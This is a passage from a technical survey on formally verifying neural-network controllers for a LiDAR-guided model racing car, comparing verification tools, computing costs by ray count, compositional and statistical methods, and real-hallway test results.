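| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds and Taylor models | yes | had to show that only one choice was possible at each step |

The last three entries in the final column come from an aircraft problem in the 2026 competition, in which the previous advisory determines which of nine networks is used. Of the competition's problems, this one most resembles a LiDAR ray switching from one wall to another, but only loosely. The controllers in the twelve problems receive at most twelve inputs, mainly quantities such as position and speed, and none takes a LiDAR scan as input. Verisig, NNV and POLAR-Express did not take part in 2026, so the newest comparison does not show which tool would now handle the racing car best.

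It does show how much depends on the representation. In the quadrotor problem, the vehicle has to climb to a set height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower. (Akinwande and colleagues, in their own comparison, had no tool that certified the quadrotor, so settings matter as well.)

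How a network is trained can affect verification time even more than the choice of tool. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two networks of the same size that steer a robot round an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

### Dividing the room into cells

All these methods follow the vehicle forward from a chosen set of starting states. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) presents an early proof method for a robot that steers by LiDAR, and this method divides up the room instead. The robot moves on a flat floor among straight-sided obstacles, and a ReLU network turns its LiDAR scan into commands.

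Suppose a wall crosses the x axis at right angles at x = 10 metres, and one laser always points 60 degrees away from that axis. When the robot is at x, the laser measures (10 − x) / cos 60°, or 2(10 − x), which is a linear function of the robot's position because the cosine is constant. The reading remains linear until the laser passes a corner and strikes a different wall. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by drawing lines through the corners of the obstacles, parallel to each laser. Within a cell, each laser strikes the same wall wherever the robot is, so the whole scan is linear in the robot's position.

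They also assume that the robot's motion follows linear equations and that time advances in steps. Everything in the loop then consists of linear pieces, so the verifier can check whether the robot could get from one cell to another in a single step. A logic solver chooses a combination of active ReLU neurons, and an optimisation program checks whether that combination is consistent with the network's weights, the motion and the scan. If it isn't, the program returns a short explanation that rules out many similar combinations.

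The answers form a map of possible moves between cells. The verifier marks the cells that contain obstacles as unsafe, then marks every cell from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no new cells. The remaining cells are safe. Unlike the racing-car proof, this result has no time limit, and the method finds the safe starting states itself instead of requiring someone to guess them. The main difficulty is the number of cells, which, according to Sun and colleagues, grows exponentially with the number of lasers and corners. To limit this growth, they first test large cells based on a few of the lasers and refine them only where necessary.

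The linear formula holds only if the lasers never turn. If the robot rotates by an unknown angle φ, the reading in the example becomes (10 − x) / cos(60° + φ), which is not linear, and the lines between the cells rotate too. Sun and colleagues therefore fix the LiDAR's heading for the whole run. They give the example of a quadrotor, which can fly sideways without turning.

Partitioning can simplify the modelling of LiDAR, which is why *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes the partitions as particularly relevant to robotic cars. But the published method does not apply to a car whose LiDAR is fixed to its body, because the lasers turn with the car. A verifier for such a car has to handle the cosine of a changing angle and track which wall each ray hits as the car turns, as Verisig does.

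## How does the cost of verification grow with the number of LiDAR rays?

Ivanov and colleagues measured how much computation verification took for sixteen controllers. Twelve had 21 LiDAR rays as input, two had 41 and two had 61. For each controller, they used Verisig to try to prove the seven-second safety property. They first cut the 20-centimetre starting range into 40 pieces of half a centimetre. When the computed sets grew too large for a proof, they tried pieces of 0.2 centimetres and then 0.1. They gave up on a controller if verification with the smallest pieces was still running after ten hours.

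The last column of the table is the average time per piece multiplied by the number of pieces. It is in processor-hours because Verisig ran each piece on one core, although the 80-core machine could run many pieces at once.

| Training and neurons per layer | Rays | Piece width | Seconds per piece | Network's share of the time | Average branches | Total processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
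| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 21 | 0.2 cm | 4,126 | 9% | 1.32 | 115 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 5,652 | 8% | 1.98 | 63 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | 21 | did not finish | | | | |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 21 | 0.2 cm | 16,758 | 17% | 2.13 | 466 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 21 | 0.2 cm | 16,308 | 17% | 1.48 | 453 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | 21 | did not finish | | | | |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 4,731 | 12% | 2.20 | 53 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 8,094 | 11% | 2.75 | 90 |
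| TD3 64, no. 3 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 8,641 | 8% | 2.73 | 96 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 22,994 | 19% | 3.03 | 255 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 21,173 | 19% | 2.90 | 235 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | 21 | 0.5 cm | 13,573 | 20% | 1.78 | 151 |
| TD3 64 | 41 | 0.2 cm | 11,915 | 5% | 2.10 | 331 |
| TD3 128 | 41 | did not finish | | | | |
| TD3 64 | 61 | did not finish | | | | |
| TD3 128 | 61 | did not finish | | | | |

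Verisig verified ten of the twelve 21-ray controllers. The quickest proof took 53 processor-hours and covered seven seconds of driving. Verisig also verified one 41-ray controller in about 330 processor-hours, except for 4 millimetres of the starting range, because the researchers stopped two of the range's 100 pieces after 24 hours. It did not finish verifying either 61-ray controller, and a full scan on this car has 1,081 rays.

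These figures come from the version published in 2020. In a 2019 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues, only seven of the 21-ray controllers passed. Verification did not finish for any of the three DDPG controllers with 128 neurons per layer, and the tool crashed on one of the TD3 controllers. The outcomes for 41 and 61 rays are the same in both versions.

### How rays multiply the work

When a ray points near a corner, the verifier must follow a separate branch for each wall the ray might hit. It then traces each branch through the network, the steering and the car's motion to the next scan, where the branch may split again.

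Rays near the same corner have a fixed order, so they do not split independently. If one ray passes to the left of the inside corner, every ray further left does too. Four uncertain rays therefore have five possible patterns, rather than the sixteen they would have if they were independent. A verifier that treats the rays one by one benefits from this only if it rules out the impossible patterns.

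Even occasional splits accumulate over many time steps. As a rough illustration, suppose the corner stays in view for 20 steps and its direction from the car is uncertain by one degree. With 21 rays spaced 11.5 degrees apart, the chance that a ray falls within that one-degree range is about 9% per step, so the verifier makes 1.7 splits on average. If each split doubles the number of branches, it ends with about three branches. The table repeats the calculation for more rays and for a smaller uncertainty.

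| Rays | Angle between rays | Branches if the corner is uncertain by 1° | Branches if it is uncertain by 0.4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11.5° | 3 | 2 |
| 41 | 5.75° | 11 | 3 |
| 61 | 3.8° | 37 | 4 |
| 1,081 | 0.25° | 95 trillion | 136 million |

With the full scan, four rays always fall within the uncertain degree, which gives five patterns at every step and 5²⁰ branches after twenty steps. Narrower starting pieces reduce this uncertainty, which is part of the exponent, and the last column shows how far the number of branches can fall as a result.

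### Is the growth exponential?

Ivanov and colleagues state that the complexity of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays. The argument above supports this claim, but their measurements are inconclusive. The ten verified 21-ray controllers averaged between 1.3 and 3 branches, and six of them averaged more than the 41-ray controller, which averaged 2.1.

Part of the explanation is that the 41-ray proof used narrower pieces. The second DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer gives an idea of the effect, if it is the same network in both versions of the study. It averaged 1.15 branches with 0.2-centimetre pieces in the preprint and 1.98 with 0.5-centimetre pieces in the published version. Narrower pieces thus kept the number of branches down for the 41-ray controller, but its proof needed 100 pieces instead of 40.

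The time per branch grew much more slowly. Verisig took between 2,150 and 3,170 seconds on each branch of a piece for the 21-ray controllers with 64 neurons per layer. It took 5,670 seconds for the 41-ray controller, about twice as long for about twice as many rays.

The 41-ray proof took between 3.4 and 6.3 times as much total processor time as the proofs for the three comparable TD3 controllers. Two ray counts are too few to establish how the time grows. The 3.4-fold increase is equally consistent with time that grows roughly with the square of the number of rays and time that doubles every 11 rays. For a full scan, quadratic growth would mean about 230,000 processor-hours, or four months on the 80-core machine. If the time doubled every 11 rays, no computer could complete the full-scan proof.

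The controllers that failed are better evidence for steep growth than the ones that passed. A controller whose branches multiply quickly is likely to run out of time and be left out of the averages. All six TD3 controllers with 21 rays passed, but only one of the four with more rays did. If the number of rays made no difference, chance would produce a result this uneven only about one time in thirty. But Ivanov and colleagues don't report why the three failed. They also trained only one controller for each of the larger set-ups, so an unusually sensitive network could explain any single failure.

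Sun and colleagues divided the floor of a twelve-cornered room into cells within which each laser always hits the same wall. There were 23,347 cells with 120 lasers and 142,487 with 298, so two and a half times as many lasers produced six times as many cells. The number of cells therefore grew with roughly the square of the number of lasers, as geometry would suggest, because each laser adds about the same number of dividing lines and the number of places where lines can cross grows with the square of the number of lines.

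The rays can hit many different patterns of walls, but the number of patterns doesn't grow exponentially. The verifier's work grows exponentially because it follows every sequence of patterns through time. Many of these sequences lead to nearly the same place, so merging them could save work.

Geng and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model of the same car. Their branches came mainly from the controller, which always steered fully left or fully right, rather than from the rays. Whenever the number of branches exceeded a fixed limit, their program grouped those whose reachable sets had nearby centres and replaced each group with one enclosing set.

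| Maximum branches per step | Proven distance from the wall (cm) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 | 49 |
| 50 | 19.9 | 74 |
| 100 | 21.0 | 109 |
| 500 | 21.0 | 336 |

The distances hold with a probability of at least 95%. Allowing more than 100 branches tripled the time without improving the distance. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied, so merging later branches did not worsen the distance. On a longer track, the enlarged sets would carry over into the next turn, where they might matter more.

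### The network's part of the cost

Ivanov and colleagues report that the neural network took roughly 10% of the verification time. In their table, its share ranges from 5% for the 41-ray controller to 20% for one with 21 rays and 128 neurons per layer. The LiDAR formulas and the car's motion took the rest.

These shares understate the effect of the network's size. For the 21-ray controllers, the rest of the calculation took between 3,800 and 7,900 seconds per piece with 64 neurons per layer, and between 10,900 and 18,700 seconds with 128, even though the car and the hallway were the same. This is probably because Flow* keeps tracking the neurons' variables while it computes the car's motion.

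Network size did not determine whether a proof succeeded, however. All three larger TD3 controllers with 21 rays passed with 0.5-centimetre pieces, whereas one of the smaller DDPG controllers needed 0.2-centimetre pieces and the verification of another never finished. In simulation, two of the DDPG controllers that had needed the narrower pieces drove very different paths depending on where they started, while the paths of two TD3 controllers stayed much closer together. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a large, smooth network can therefore be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

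This also complicates any comparison between ray counts. Two DDPG controllers with 21 rays and 128 neurons per layer each took more than 450 processor-hours to verify, well above the 331 for the 41-ray controller. A network's training and size could affect verification time more than doubling its input does.

### From benchmark proposal to later studies

When Radoslav Ivanov proposed the car for the annual tool competition in 2020, the simplest version had 21 rays. Stanley Bak, who studies verification, asked for ReLU networks, a common file format and an example run to check other tools against. Ivanov could offer the ReLU networks and the example run, but had no general converter for the file format. ttj wanted to leave the problem out that year but called it a good candidate for the future. By 2026 the organisers had still not adopted it.

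The car instead became a shared test case outside the competition, where researchers mostly kept to 21 rays. *ModelGuard* (2021) used 88 of the real car's LiDAR recordings to test a method for checking whether a model fits its data. Cleaveland and colleagues used the 21-ray model to estimate risk, and Lin and colleagues used it to test a safety monitor. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) extended the proof to any track built from five kinds of segment.

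Verification can take much longer even when the number of rays stays the same. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, the most computationally demanding of these studies, reused the second TD3 controller with 64 neurons per layer, which had taken 90 processor-hours to verify in 2020. The study added one network that imitates reflections and another that removes them. The proof then needed 8,236 pieces, which averaged about a fortieth of a millimetre wide, and a piece took 10,733 seconds. The total was about 24,600 processor-hours, or 270 times the original.

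The average number of branches rose from 2.75 to 6.88, partly because the first added network classifies each ray as missing or present, and both results may be possible within one set of positions. The fixed order that limits the patterns at a corner does not limit these combinations. If four rays may each be missing or present, the verifier may have to consider all sixteen combinations.

As of late 2026, the largest raw LiDAR input in any closed-loop proof appears to be the 41 rays of the 2020 controller, or 21 rays if the proof must cover the starting range without gaps. Sun and colleagues handled 298 lasers, but only when dividing up the floor, which took 87 seconds. They tested their network analysis on single cells and single moves between cells. For a network with two layers of 40 neurons, preparing one cell took between 54 and 216 seconds. At 100 seconds each, the 142,487 cells would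 take more than five months on their computer. Other recent proofs replace the rays with a summary of how well perception works, including those by Geng and colleagues and by Păsăreanu (2025) in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*.

No published study seems to have tried the faster Verisig 2.0 on the 61-ray controllers. How many more rays its fourteenfold speed-up would allow depends on how quickly computing time grows. If computing time grows with the square of the number of rays, Verisig 2.0 could handle nearly four times as many rays in the same time, or about 150. If it doubles with every 11 additional rays, Verisig 2.0 could handle only about 40 more.

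### How many rays does driving need?

A proof for 1,081 rays may be unnecessary, because racing controllers often use far fewer. *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2024) reduced the scan to 20 evenly spaced rays. Its simpler networks also received inputs that the controllers verified in 2020 lacked: the car's speed and the two previous observations, which could indicate how the car was turning.

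*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reduced the LiDAR input to ten values, each an average over part of the scan, and used them with speed and steering angle on a physical car that drove at up to 2 metres per second. Averaging makes the network smaller, but it would not help a verifier in the same way as dropping rays, because an exact observation model would still have to include every ray that was averaged.

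The evidence for larger scans is mixed. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, report that earlier studies in the standard F1TENTH simulator used 20 rays and found no benefit from more. In their own, more detailed simulator, 20 rays were not enough. They chose 170 rays across the front 120 degrees and saw no improvement above 300. Their task was harder than driving through a hallway at constant throttle because the controller also set the throttle and had to race close to the limit of the tyres' grip.

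The number of rays a car needs also depends on its surroundings. At a distance of 5 metres, neighbouring rays of a 21-ray scan are a metre apart. That is close enough to detect a wall, but a pole 10 centimetres wide could stand between two rays until the car was half a metre away, with time for about two steering decisions at top speed. With the 170-ray layout, at least one ray would hit the pole from 8 metres away. The hallway in the 2020 proof was empty, so this problem could not arise there.

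Verisig could handle a network of the size used in the 2026 racing study. The network has two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, like the smaller controllers from 2020, and about 15,000 adjustable parameters, fewer than the larger 2020 controllers. The 170 rays and the changing throttle would make verification difficult. Considering only the rays, if processor time grew with the square of their number, extending the 41-ray proof to 170 rays would take about 5,700 processor-hours, or three days on the 80-core machine. If processor time doubled with every 11 additional rays, the 170-ray proof would take more than a year on that machine.

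## Can verification avoid modelling every ray?

Much of the computation in the 2020 proofs went into following every wall that each ray might hit, through seventy steering decisions. Researchers have since tried to avoid this. Some divide the drive into short parts and prove each part safe on its own. Others replace the rays in the proof with something simpler, either a bound on how far the car can misjudge its position or a neural network trained to imitate the sensor.

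### Assume-guarantee reasoning

These methods all build on assume-guarantee reasoning, a way of verifying a system part by part. An engineer splits the system into two parts, M₁ and M₂, and looks for an assumption A about M₂ that is enough to make M₁ safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also has the property P. The basic rule is

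if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the combined system and "true" stands for no assumption at all.

For a car, M₁ could be the controller and the equations of motion, and M₂ the sensor and the network that interprets its readings. The assumption A might be that the estimated distance to the wall is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres. An engineer can then prove ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ without any LiDAR formulas. The difficult part is then proving ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, the claim that the estimates are that accurate.

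Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which rules out only those estimates that could lead to an unsafe state. They applied the method to an aircraft that taxis by camera. They considered it infeasible to prove that the camera and its network satisfy the assumption, so they proposed a monitor that checks the network's outputs against it during operation. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies the same logic inside a network, breaking the verification of one large network into a series of smaller problems that need less memory.

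### One proof for each kind of track segment

An assumption can also connect two stretches of a drive. If a car that enters a corner within 10 centimetres of the middle always leaves it at least that close to the middle, it can take any number of such corners.

In 2021, Ivanov and colleagues used this idea for tracks built from straights and 90-degree and 120-degree turns, each to the left or right. Each of the five kinds of segment has a pre-region, the set of states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, the set in which it may leave. For each kind, the verifier must show that the car gets from anywhere in the pre-region to the post-region without a crash. Every post-region must also fit inside the pre-region of whatever segment comes next. Since the track isn't known in advance, this has to hold for all 25 ordered pairs of segments, but these checks only compare sets. The reachability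 calculations, which take more computation, are needed only for the five kinds of segment.

Choosing the regions by hand is difficult. A pre-region that is too large contains starting states that lead to a crash, and tends to produce a larger post-region, which may not fit into the next segment. A program therefore infers the regions from simulated runs. If a run crashes, its starting state must lie outside the pre-region. If a run starts inside the pre-region and finishes outside the post-region, the post-region must grow to include the finishing state. The program finds the smallest boxes that agree with all the runs so far, simulates more runs to look for contradictions, and repeats. Verisig must then prove that the final boxes work for every starting state, because simulation can't show this.

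Each kind of segment has its own controller, which reads 21 rays and has two layers of 64 neurons. Other networks choose which controller to use. They can choose wrongly because the LiDAR's range is 5 metres, so a sharp turn may look exactly like a straight segment when the car enters it. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the five controllers and the networks that choose between them as a single system, including cases where the wrong controller is chosen.

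They succeeded, but needed three or four attempts with different rewards to train a controller that passed. The reward encouraged the car to return to the middle after a turn, so that the regions would fit together. The required clearance from the walls was also smaller, 15 centimetres instead of 30. Each segment's proof still contains the formulas for all 21 rays, so the method removes the limit on the length of the drive but not on the number of rays.

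### A table of perception mistakes

In 2025, Păsăreanu and four co-authors published a scenario-based method that keeps the division into segments but drops the ray formulas. They trained a network to estimate the car's state from 21 simulated rays. On separate test scans, they counted how often the network gave each possible estimate for each true state. The resulting table of probabilities replaces both the LiDAR and the network.

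A table needs a finite number of rows, so the car moves on a 15-by-17 grid with eight possible headings. At each step, it either keeps its heading or turns 45 degrees, then moves one cell. A segment counts as a failure if the car hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps.

For each segment, a program computes a list b of failure probabilities, one for each starting state, and a matrix A with the probabilities of the states in which a successful car finishes. The failure probabilities for two segments in a row are

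b₁ + A₁b₂,

because the car either fails in the first segment or gets through it and fails in the second. Computing A and b for left turns, right turns and straights took six minutes on a laptop. After that, any track required only matrix multiplication.

The table below gives the highest failure probability when the car starts in the stated position with a probability of at least 90%.

| Track | Start in the middle, facing forward | Start to the right of the middle |
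|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
| Right turn, two straights, left turn | 51.4% | 51.3% |

Such results help an engineer more than a proof attempt that ends in "unknown", because they show that the car's problem is with left turns.

For tracks of unknown length, the method bounds the probability of failure over k segments. If each segment fails with a probability of at most ε, and a car that completes one always meets the starting condition for the next, the probability of a failure anywhere in the k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For right turns and straights in any order, the smallest usable ε was 13%, which gives a bound of 43% for four segments and 75% for ten. With left turns included, ε was 74%. The paper warns against taking these probabilities at face value because the model is so simplified.

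Besides using a grid, the model simplifies the problem by assuming that the car always knows which kind of segment it is in, whereas Ivanov and colleagues had allowed for mistakes. It also draws a new perception error at every step, independently of the one before. On a real car, a shiny panel could cause the same error for many steps in a row, which is much more dangerous than an occasional mistake that the next scan corrects.

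The probabilities also depend on the conditions in the test data. In the same paper's aircraft example, the perception network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Pooling the two sets gave a failure probability of 31% for a taxi run. Separate tables gave 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark, so the pooled figure was wrong for both.

### Conformal prediction

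On a continuous track, an engineer can bound the size of the perception error instead of listing every mistake. Conformal prediction provides such a bound from recorded errors. Take N recorded runs, note one error for each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen failure rate α, the bound is the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new run's error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and a failure rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

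If the new run is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Exchangeable means that reordering all 100 runs would not change their joint probability. The errors can have any distribution, but a finite bound at 95% requires at least 19 old runs.

Errors within a single run are not exchangeable. A car that misjudges its position now will probably still misjudge it a tenth of a second later. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide the failure rate among the steps. For a run of 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%, and with 1,000 recorded runs the bound is the largest error in any run at that step. A less wasteful approach is to treat each run as one data point, for example by recording only its largest error.

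### Error bounds that depend on the car's position

A single bound for the whole run must be large enough for the place on the track where the errors are largest. In simulations of the racing car, Geng and colleagues found most of the large errors near the corner, so they let the bound vary with the car's position.

Their perception system reduces the 21 rays to two numbers, the car's distance from a reference path and its heading error. A neural network makes the initial estimate, and a particle filter refines it by tracking 2,000 guesses about where the car is. The controller is a simple rule, not a trained network. It steers 15 degrees one way if the sum of the two numbers is positive and 15 degrees the other way if it is negative.

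The verifier calculates the true sum from the car's position and heading, then adds an interval from −η to η, where η is the error bound. It does not analyse the perception network or the filter, and within the proof it makes no difference whether the car has 21 rays or 1,081.

Geng and colleagues divided the track into rectangles, each with its own error bound η. For every recorded run, they noted the largest error in each rectangle. The rectangles' individual failure rates add up to 5%, so a run has at most a 5% chance of breaking any of the bounds. In runs that break none, the car stays inside the computed sets.

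Dividing the failure rate makes each bound stricter. With nine rectangles and equal shares, each would get 0.56%. If 1,000 recorded runs all cross a rectangle, its bound is then the fifth-largest error among them, instead of the fiftieth-largest with a single region. Using more rectangles therefore only helps if the errors differ from place to place. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chose the rectangles and their failure rates. It gave extra weight to places that the car visits often, or early in the run, when an error has more time to grow.

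The data were 4,000 simulated runs, each lasting 50 steps, or five seconds, and starting within an area of 20 centimetres by 1 metre. The researchers used 1,000 runs to choose the rectangles, another 1,000 to compute the bounds and the remaining 2,000 to test them. Using the same runs for both the rectangles and the bounds would have made the bounds too optimistic. They aimed for a probability of 95% and compared the result with that of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of position.

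| | Bounds that vary with position (nine rectangles) | Best bounds that vary with time |
|---|---|---|
| Proven distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.479 m² |
| Verification time | 212 hours | 198 hours |
| Test runs that kept within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.7% |

The gain on the racing car was thus about one centimetre. It was larger on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to gather speed between two hills. In this version, a network estimated the car's position from images. Position-dependent bounds reduced the total size of the reachable sets by about a fifth, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

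The racing-car proof also took a long time, 212 hours, even without the rays. That is in the same range as the 53 to 466 processor-hours of the successful 21-ray proofs from 2020, although those covered two more seconds of driving. The steering rule accounted for most of this time, because it creates two branches whenever the interval for the sum includes zero. A controller that steered gently near zero would avoid this branching, but Geng and colleagues did not test one on the racing car.

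The 95% applies to a randomly chosen start combined with random perception errors, so runs from one small part of the starting area could leave the computed sets much more often than one time in twenty. Because the recorded runs were simulated, the bound applies only to further simulated runs with the same controller. A bound for the real car would require recording many real runs and independently measuring the car's true position in each.

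### Merging branches

Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging those that had led to similar places. Each branch is a Taylor model. To merge K of them, T₁ to T_K, the program first takes their average,

T̄ = (T₁ + … + T_K) / K,

and then widens its error interval until it covers the largest difference between T̄ and any of the originals.

Suppose two branches put the car at 1.00 + 0.10s and 1.04 + 0.10s metres, where s represents the starting position and lies between −1 and 1. They can be merged into their average, 1.02 + 0.10s, with an error of 2 centimetres either way. The merged model covers both branches exactly and still shows how the position depends on the start.

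The result is worse if the branches are 1.00 + 0.10s and 1.00 − 0.10s. Both cover the range from 0.90 to 1.10 metres, but their average is 1.00 with an error of 10 centimetres either way. The range hasn't grown, but the dependence on the start is lost, so later steps can't use it to cancel errors. The program would still treat these branches as a perfect match, because it compares only the midpoints of their sets. Geng and colleagues suggest that the error a merger adds would be a better measure, though it takes longer to compute.

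The 212-hour proof allowed up to 300 branches at each step. The 49-hour proof allowed only 25, so the program had to merge dissimilar branches while the car was still taking the corner. As a result, it proved a distance of only 9 centimetres, which would meet neither the 30-centimetre requirement of 2020 nor the 15-centimetre one of 2021.

### Verifying a learned model of the sensor

A verifier can replace the sensor with a neural network that imitates it, instead of bounding the perception error. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for cameras, which have no equivalent of the LiDAR formulas. Everything in the loop except the vehicle's motion is then a neural network, so the verifier can use the fast bound-propagation methods developed for large networks.

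Two recent studies verified a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a driving simulator: Geng and colleagues' study of deterministic world models, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). The second study used one image model for greyscale images and another for colour.

| | Geng and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, colour |
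|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 96 × 96 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Length of run | 20 steps (2 s) | 238 steps (11.9 s) | 238 steps (11.9 s) |
| Starting distance | 6 to 8 m | 0 to 60 m | 0 to 60 m |
| Starting speed | 6 to 6.4 m/s | 0 to 30 m/s | 0 to 30 m/s |
| Share of starts left undecided | 56% | none | 18% |
| Computing time | 800 seconds on a CPU | 1,043 GPU-hours | 550 GPU-hours |

The studies differ on how an image model should handle variation. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which add random numbers to the state so that the same position can produce different pictures. These numbers have no physical meaning, and a verifier has to allow for every combination of them. Geng and colleagues therefore removed them, so that each state produces only one image. On their four test problems, this made the computed range for the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower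 than with a GAN.

However, a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in light. Akinwande and colleagues gave their colour model one extra input, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier covers this whole range at every step, so the result holds for any height of the sun, as the model renders it. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN that earlier researchers built for the same colour images, which was too large to verify on the available hardware.

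For the greyscale problem, Akinwande and colleagues kept an existing GAN and improved the verifier. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Cai, Fan and Bak had left 3,868 of these undecided in 2025. The new procedure first runs thousands of simulations in each cell to look for crashes. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards from the start and, if that doesn't prove the cell safe, backwards from the collision. The cell is safe if the states the car can reach halfway through don't overlap with the states from which it could still crash. The procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the safe cells needed the backward calculation.

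The car's braking limit accounts for most of the 35% of cells with a crash. The modelled car can slow down by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In roughly 32% of the starting region, the obstacle is too close for any controller to stop the car in time.

### What does the proof cover if the learned model is wrong?

The safety proof covers only a car that sees images the learned model can generate, a limit both studies state. If the real camera produces any other image, the controller may respond with a command that the verifier never considered. The LiDAR formulas have the same limit, but an engineer can read them and identify situations in which they fail, such as near a reflective wall, while a learned model may be wrong in situations nobody has thought to check.

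The researchers could measure only their models' average quality. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the colour model scored 0.82 on images it had not seen in training, and the older GAN scored 0.49. All of these images came from one simulated town. The height of the sun was the only condition the colour model could vary, so the proof does not cover rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar obstacle.

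The model's images may not need to be perfect, since the car's safety depends only on how the controller reacts to them. Geng and colleagues trained their model partly on this basis. They covered small patches of each real image, measured how much the controller's command changed, and penalised the model more heavily for errors in the patches that changed the command more. They also penalised the model directly when its image led to a different command from the real one. Adding this direct penalty reduced the average error in the Mountain Car controller's commands from 0.25 to 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1.

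This training ties the model to one controller. When Geng and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty a thousandfold, the commands remained accurate, but the image errors grew to between three and eleven times those of a model trained without the penalty. Such a model reproduces the features that affect this controller's commands at the expense of the rest of the image, and a retrained controller might respond to other features. A small average error in the commands also doesn't bound the largest error. Extending the proof to the real camera would require such a bound, which is again the premise ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ of the assume-guarantee rule. A statistical bound on the gap between the model and the real vehicle could satisfy this premise, but Geng and colleagues leave it to future work.

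Akinwande and colleagues verified a system that uses greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels over 238 steps. This is encouraging for LiDAR, because each image contains 1,024 values, almost as many as the 1,081 rays of a full scan. With a network that imitated the whole scan, the verifier would also not have to follow a separate branch for every wall. So far, though, researchers seem to have used learned models on the racing car only for the sensor's faults, and to have kept the exact formulas for the rays.

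A learned scan would be least accurate around corners, where the car most needs accuracy. When a slight turn makes a ray miss the inside corner, its reading can jump from 2.14 to 3.74 metres. A network trained on such scans would probably smooth out the jump and return about 3 metres, where there is no wall. The verifier would avoid the branch, but it would prove the car safe in a hallway with a slightly different corner.

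## Did the controllers verified in simulation drive the real car safely?

The verified controllers usually drove the real car safely when the hallway resembled the model, but they were much less reliable when it didn't. With most reflective surfaces covered, the ten verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall. With nothing covered, they completed 64 of 100, and one crashed in all ten of its runs. The two controllers that Verisig failed to verify did about as well as the others in the covered hallway, so passing verification did not predict safer driving there.

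Ivanov and colleagues ran the experiment in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They tested all twelve controllers with 21 rays, including the two without a finished proof, but none with 41 or 61. Each controller drove ten runs of seven seconds in the covered hallway and ten in the uncovered one, for a total of 240 runs, or at most 28 minutes of driving. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

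### How well did the LiDAR model fit the hallway?

When Ivanov and colleagues checked the model's predictions on the parked car, more than 90% of the non-reflected readings were within 5 centimetres of the prediction. This supports the model's geometry but is weak evidence that the proof's assumptions hold on a moving car. The figure excludes reflected rays, so it does not show how common reflections are. Because the car was parked, the check also did not test readings taken during a turn. And the proof assumes exact distances, so it does not cover even errors of a few centimetres.

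A controller with 21 rays also needs all of them to be accurate at once. If each reading had a 10% chance of being more than 5 centimetres off, independently of the rest, only about 11% of scans would have all 21 rays within that limit. The errors were probably not independent, however, because a mistake in measuring the car's orientation, which the researchers blame for most of the larger errors, would shift many rays together. If the researchers are right, much of the error came from the check and not from the LiDAR model.

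### The 240 runs

The second column of the table gives the width of the starting pieces that Verisig needed. Narrower pieces mean a more difficult proof.

| Controller | Pieces in the proof | Safe runs, covered hallway | Safe runs, uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
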